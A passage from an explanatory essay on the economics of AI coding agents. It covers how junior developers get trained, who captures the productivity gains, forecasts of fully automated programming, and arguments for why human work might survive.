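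Gans also finds that inventors gain extra from automating tasks whose meaning the machine removes, which can lead them to automate the more meaningful, lower-paid ones. How much this matters for programming depends on what programmers value. A developer who mainly enjoys seeing clinics use the software would lose little, while the database manager might lose a lot. Official statistics would miss the loss either way, since the developer in the example resigned. A researcher could look for it by asking developers, "How much of the work you answer for do you understand well enough to defend, and would you still choose this job at the same pay?"

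### How beginners become experts

Companies are reluctant to pay for general training because a rival can hire the worker once she has finished it. The economist Gary Becker described this problem, and Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that many professions solved it by having beginners do simple work that earns the firm money while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts, and in software, beginners fix small bugs. If AI does this work, firms lose the income that paid for the training.

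*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. The apprentice has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for training. AI makes simple work nearly worthless, so the firm earns nothing from a beginner until she outperforms AI. But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which makes training more valuable. If a trained worker produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a beginner who can only just outperform AI, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

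A simplified version of the argument, in which the apprentice works without pay until she is fully trained, shows where e comes from:

1. The apprentice can leave at any time and earn what she is already able to produce.
2. To keep her, the firm must teach her fast enough to make staying worthwhile. If she discounts future income at 20 percent a year, her output has to grow at that rate.
3. The firm keeps what she produces in the meantime. Longer training gives it more years of her work, but she has to start at a lower level.
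4. With continuous compounding, the firm does best with 1/0.2, or five, years of training. Her output then grows by a factor of e, so she starts at 1/e of a trained worker's output.
5. If AI already does work at that level, the firm has to start her higher up, and the training is shorter and earns it less.

The table applies this to an invented example.

| | Before AI | AI does the simple work | AI also doubles a trained worker's output |
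|---|---|---|---|
| Trained worker's yearly output | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Yearly output a beginner needs to beat AI | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ratio | None | 1.5 | 3 |
| Length of training | 5 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| Present value of the apprentice's work to the firm | $276,000 | $203,000 | $552,000 |

In the model, if recruiting and teaching an apprentice costs $250,000, the firm stops training when AI does only the simple work, and starts again if AI also makes trained workers much more productive. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) notes that a company could estimate the ratio of what its best-trained people produce with AI to what AI produces alone. Coding agents have raised both figures, and the model's prediction depends on which grows faster.

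In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) shows that training can get worse even if companies hire as many beginners as before. In his model, beginners learn unwritten skills from the expert they work beside and become as good as that expert. When AI does some of the simple tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, so the remaining beginners learn from weaker mentors. Ide cites a study of a large American company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

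Economic output in the model grows by a factor of n^θ per generation, where n is the number of beginners each working expert trains and θ measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts n from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately jumps by 68 percent, partly because machines do the tasks better and partly because the beginners released by top experts allow weaker experts to start their own projects. But output then grows by 10 percent per generation instead of 30. After three generations of about ten years each, it is slightly lower than it would have been without automation. Ide chose these numbers to show how the model works, so the 30 years are not a forecast.

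The best experts automate too much because they don't receive the full value of the training they give. A beginner would gladly pay to work beside a top expert, but she has no savings and can't borrow against her future skills, because a bank can't repossess them. When deciding how much to automate, the expert therefore ignores part of what the beginner would have gained from training. The firm and its customers benefit immediately, while beginners lose training and, later, everybody who depends on their skills is worse off. The firm will also find senior staff scarcer, but it bears only part of that loss because it can hire people its competitors have trained.

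Automation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose each project needs 1.2 beginners instead of 1.7, but AI saves the expert so much time that she runs 1.5 projects instead of one. She now trains 1.8 beginners instead of 1.7, and growth speeds up. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better. In software, senior developers' time seems scarce. At the company that set out to double its merged pull requests, the load on each reviewer doubled. But there is little direct evidence on whether beginners are moving to weaker mentors, and Ide cites only anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them.

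Some employers have tried to keep training beginners. Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) reports that IBM's planned increase in the United States includes software developers. Its head of human resources said that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so "You have to rewrite every job". In IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*, she warns that without new recruits "the well simply dries up" within three to five years. According to the same article, Matt Beane, who studies technology management, recommends that software companies have a senior employee give a small group of beginners an absurdly difficult goal, such as building a system for a million users in a few days with AI, and then question them about their choices. Beane also scores tasks by how much AI speeds them up and how much people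 learn from them, so that companies can avoid automating the ones that teach the most.

IBM sells AI and advice on how to use it, so it stands to gain from this story, and a tripling can start from a low base. Other evidence points the other way. *A proposal* (2026), a blog post on hiring junior engineers, cites Anthropic's statement that the share of juniors among the engineers it hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent since 2025. Not every firm can copy IBM easily, either. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that only work AI can't do still turns beginners into experts. A firm that wants its own experts must therefore give beginners its hardest tasks and accept worse results for a while.

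Optimists reply that AI can teach. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) suggests that a good in-house assistant could immediately give a junior analyst examples and explanations that used to take months to gather informally. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, lists several experiments in which beginners gained most from AI. One analysis combined field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who used an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

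But these experiments measured people's output with AI, which can rise while they learn less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse when they later took an exam alone. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably worse than those of students without AI.

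How much people learn about programming also depends on how the AI is set up. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 people learned with one of three AI tools. Those who had a workbench for running code and a tutor that withheld complete solutions learned more than those with an ordinary chatbot, though the trial had no group without AI. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) found that AI-made teaching material improved immediate results at a Dutch university but not at a Canadian one. So AI can teach, but a coding agent at work normally gives the complete solution, like the chatbot that lowered the exam scores.

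Some of the skills that beginners miss out on learning may also stop mattering. In *Beyond the Commit*, one developer valued having read "tons and tons of stack traces", the records a program leaves when it crashes, while another compared such skills to handwriting. Whether these skills still matter will depend on what people need to know to supervise AI. Before an employer automates its beginners' work, it should know who will be able to check the AI's work in ten years and who is paying to train them.

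### Who receives the gains

At the dental company with light checking, eight developers can do the work of ten. If each costs $150,000 a year, employing two fewer saves the company $300,000. After spending, say, $60,000 of that on the agents, it could use the remaining $240,000 to give each of the eight a $30,000 raise, increase its owners' profit, or lower the prices it charges clinics. If only one company sold such agents, it could charge close to $300,000 and take nearly all the savings, and the same two jobs would still be lost.

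Competition largely decides how the gain is split. If rival software companies use the same agents, they can undercut one another until the clinics get most of the saving. If experienced developers are hard to find, their pay rises. Garicano uses a model by Ide and the economist Eduard Talamàs to work out what the owners of AI can charge. While there is too little computing power to solve every problem worth solving, its price equals what AI could earn working alone. If AI solves 60 percent of problems worth $1,000 each, its owner collects $600 per attempt. Once there is more than enough computing power, its price falls to zero and the gain goes to others.

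The model also predicts that AI that works on its own will displace people who do routine work and help the best experts, while AI that only answers questions will help beginners most. That would explain why beginners did well in the experiments with coding assistants but may do worse with agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, reports that advertisements for beginner software developers fell by 27 percent in four years while senior developers' pay rose sharply. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain part of that fall, as they do for technical hiring in general.

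Official figures suggest that employees across software publishing received most of the recent productivity gain, because their hourly pay rose almost as fast as output per hour in 2025. If prices had stayed the same, employees would have received nearly the same share of sales revenue as in 2024. These averages include managers and sales staff and cover every cause of higher productivity, so they don't show how companies divided the gain from AI.

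Owners may expect a larger share in future. Block aims to quadruple its gross profit per employee, and average pay would also have to quadruple for employees to keep their share. Customers have probably gained little from agents so far, at least in the amount of software they get, since Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in finished software after companies adopted agents. With data on software prices and the fees that software companies pay for AI, one could also work out how much of each dollar that AI saves a software company goes to its developers, owners, customers and AI supplier, which job counts don't measure.

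## What if AI could do everything a programmer does?

Almost all the evidence on jobs comes from workplaces where AI does part of the work and a person does the rest. Firms that adopted coding agents kept most of their engineers, radiologists earn more than they did when Hinton predicted that AI would replace them, and banks still employed tellers decades after cash machines arrived. These workers were protected because at least one necessary task still required a person. If AI could do every task in a developer's week, that protection would be gone, and we could learn little from these cases.

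### The last task

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. A worker becomes more valuable as machines take over some of her tasks, but only until they can do all of them.

Suppose a developer at the dental software company has handed nine of her ten tasks to agents and now only checks releases. Her product brings in $500,000 a year, and the company can't sell it unchecked. The company would pay her nearly all of that if it had to, but other developers would do the job for $180,000, so she earns $180,000. Then an agent learns to check releases as well as she does for $20,000 a year. The company now has no reason to pay anybody more than $20,000 for checking. Until then, her pay may have been rising and her employer hiring, so she would have seen no warning in the employment figures.

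The end could come before AI has visibly reached the last task, because companies in this model buy machines in batches. One purchase could cover the last three or four tasks together. Demirer and colleagues call this pattern "lumpy" automation.

A whole occupation would probably change less abruptly than one job. Agents would be able to do all of some developers' work years before they could do all of others'. Companies can also cut jobs before agents can do every task. If agents do everything except one task that takes each of ten developers four hours a week, one person can do that task for all ten, and nine jobs disappear unless customers want ten times as much software. The decline could take a decade or more, as it did for tellers.

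### How close is it?

The most prominent short-timeline forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first milestone below, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, defines the other two. The forecast for the first milestone is older and comes from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

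| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

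The 2027 forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

Only the last milestone answers this section's question. The other two compare having only AI with having only people. Suppose AI alone would produce 100 units of software, the engineers alone 20, and both together 150. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the first milestone. But it keeps the engineers as long as the extra 50 units are worth more than their pay.

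The group's largest piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

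METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times the old pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The figure was only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

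Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, or 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Most of their simple methods for extending recent trends put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027, and one based on staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

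Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues treat the surprise as a reason to expect AI sooner, but it is also a reason to trust the model less, and they could not firmly establish why it had been wrong. Their earlier forecasts had predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent.

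Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

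Both findings can be right, since the companies use different measures and may use AI differently. Neither measures how many programmers a company still needs. METR's estimate makes it more plausible that AI will soon do all of a developer's tasks, but predicting a date from faster benchmark gains still requires extrapolation.

### Horses and comparative advantage

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of workers in production would shrink as the role of horses in farming had, when tractors first reduced it and then eliminated it. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, about six times as many as in 1840, even though railways and the telegraph had taken over some of their work. Someone looking at those figures in 1900 could have concluded that machines created work for horses, but by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

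Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an hour on a cluster of computers can produce either $900 worth of drug research or clinic software that a developer would write for $90. Using the cluster for clinic software would give up $900 to save $90. Its owner therefore uses it for drug research, and the clinics hire the developer, even though AI programs better than she does. Serôdio makes this point in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, arguing that the value of the computing power's next best use matters as well as its price.

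The protection weakens as computing power becomes plentiful. Once the owners have done the most valuable drug research, another hour of it may be worth only $50. They will then use the cluster to write the clinic software for anything above $50, so the developer can't charge more than that. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their owners kept them only while their work was worth more than their feed. A person's wage can likewise fall below what it costs to live. Unlike horses, people can own the machines and vote on how to tax them, so Leontief's comparison to horses is a better guide to wages than to what happens to people.

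### Work without a share of the growth

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long-run economy if computers could do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and computing power kept growing without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an Anthropic advisory council. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary.

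Comparative advantage can't reserve a bottleneck for people. If AI did half of the essential work and people the other half, AI's half would grow with computing power while the human half stayed the same size, and the human half would hold back the whole economy. Computers therefore end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. People can still do it alongside them, but a worker then earns only the value of the computing power she saves:

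wage = A × α

Here A is what one unit of computing power can produce elsewhere, and α is the number of units AI needs to do a developer's work. If an hour of computing is worth $2 and AI needs 30 such hours to do one hour of the developer's work, she can earn $60 an hour.

Under this formula, a programmer's pay depends on whether AI improves faster at programming than at other work. If AI became twice as efficient at everything, α would halve but A would double, so she would still earn $60. If it became twice as efficient only at programming, her pay would fall to about $30. AI has improved especially fast at programming, which is the worse case for her.

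Total wages needn't fall. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so if markets are competitive, workers as a whole must earn at least as much as they used to. This applies only to total wages, so programmers could still lose while other workers gain. The argument also fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy.

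But workers get almost none of the growth. If H is the computing power needed to do everyone's work and Q is the amount the economy has, labour's share of income is at most H / (Q + H). When the two are equal, workers get at most half. When Q is 100 times as large as H, they get at most about 1 percent, even if their wages haven't changed. Restrepo suggests sharing the rest through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource like land.

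How suddenly wages fall depends on whether good enough AI or computing power is scarce. If companies have plenty of computing power and are waiting for better AI, the pay of people with a particular skill drops at once when AI masters their last task, as in the dental example. If AI can already do the work but computing power is short, companies automate gradually and wages change smoothly. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations per second, equal to 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do a person's work, computing power would have stayed scarce for a long time. But AI may need far less for programming, and companies have added a great deal of computing power since.

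### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect a much slower change in the economy as a whole, because tasks depend on one another. They compare the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy and machines become infinitely good at it, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

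where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of the economy and all mental work at about a third. Their preferred σ is 0.3.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from perfect software | Gain from perfect mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Programmers could lose their jobs even though the numbers in the software column are small. If machines did every software task perfectly and for free, the economy might grow by only 2 percent, but nobody would pay a person to do those tasks. The gains would go to people who do what machines can't, such as looking after a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building. Programmers would have to move into those jobs, which would push down pay there.

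In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, if machines improve at the rate typical of past American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If every industry improves as fast as computer manufacturing did, growth explodes around 2060. They call their measurement of past automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links.

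The simulations and Restrepo's model lead to opposite long-run results for workers because they make different assumptions about whether some essential work will always need a person. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do even 3 percent of essential tasks, labour's share of income eventually rises to 100 percent, because everything else becomes almost free. If machines can do every task, that share falls to zero, as in Restrepo's model, even if people still do supplementary work.

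In programming, the best candidate for work that would stay with people is deciding what to build. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still choose which matrix to invert. That is true of today's machines, but an AI that could do everything a programmer does could also choose what to build.

### Someone to hold responsible

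In an essay for Silicon Continent, Garicano argues that companies would still need people even if AI matched them at every task. Companies consist of people with conflicting goals, and somebody has to decide who loses. No contract covers every case, so a company also needs a person with the authority to settle the ones nobody foresaw. People accept such decisions because they can sue, fire or publicly blame the person who made them, whereas an AI has no job or reputation to lose.

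Suppose a new release of the dental software lets strangers see patients' records. The clinics will sue the company, not the developer who approved the change. The developer usually has no licence to lose, unlike an accountant who signs an audit. The company needs somebody with authority over the product, but that could be its owner. Garicano expects the surviving work to include "more managers", and his argument supports keeping a manager more strongly than keeping a programmer.

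If a person must be responsible for the software, the number of jobs this protects depends on what that person has to do. Suppose AI agents make 200 changes a week and a person can properly understand 25. The company needs eight people if the person responsible must understand each change, but only one if she just has to sign a summary. A law requiring understanding would therefore preserve far more jobs than one requiring a signature, but it would also make the software more expensive.

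Laws could also change to give AI the standing to decide. Garicano concedes that this is possible "in principle", though the courts, company registers and professional licences that give people that standing took centuries to build. Insurance could be a quicker route. If insurers had good records of how often AI-approved releases failed, they could cover the damage for a fee, and clinics might accept compensation without having anyone to blame.

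Serôdio adds that companies employ people, instead of buying each service separately, because they can't write down everything the work will require or see how hard someone is trying. He thinks AI would have to remove those obstacles before it could end wage labour, and points out that factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity. The first point explains why a company that needs people hires them as employees, but it doesn't show that the company needs people, since if an agent does the work there is no worker whose effort has to be judged. The slow change in factories is a better reason to expect delay, although programmers have taken up agents much faster than factories took up electric motors.

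### Buyers who want a person

Imas expects human work to survive because some buyers want a person to do it. As Silicon Continent summarises the argument, AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, so people have more to spend on things like teaching, care, craft and live performance, where the person is part of what they buy. A similar shift in spending helped take farming from 40 percent of American workers in 1900 to under 2 percent today. In experiments, Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people pay extra for something others can't have. Imas and Graelin Mandel found that this premium halves when a machine made the thing.

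Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked that touch, and assumes that enough computing power can make up for whatever the machine lacks. That assumption works for medicine, where people mostly want to get well, but not for things people want because a person made them, since no amount of computing power can turn a machine's painting into a person's. If people kept spending a tenth of their income on such things, workers could keep up to a tenth of all income however much computing power grew, and Restrepo's result would fail. A tenth may be plausible, given that Friis and Riley found many Americans morally opposed to automating about 12 percent of occupations however well AI performed.

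Software is about the worst case for this argument, because most buyers don't care who wrote the code. A clinic, for example, just wants its bookings to be right. A few buyers might pay for a video game by a designer they admire, and some people will pay a person to teach them programming, but that work would employ only a small fraction of today's developers. By Imas's argument, the rest could find work in another occupation, such as nursing or teaching, which takes years of training.

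Customs can also change. Bank customers once expected to deal with a teller, and many now prefer an app. A government could try to preserve demand for human work by requiring companies to label what AI has made, but buyers would have reason to pay more for human work only if they could trust the labels. A patient can see that her nurse is a person, but a clinic can't tell from a program whether a person wrote it. A developer who charged extra for handwritten code would have to prove that it was handwritten, and a competitor could make the same claim about code written by an AI agent.
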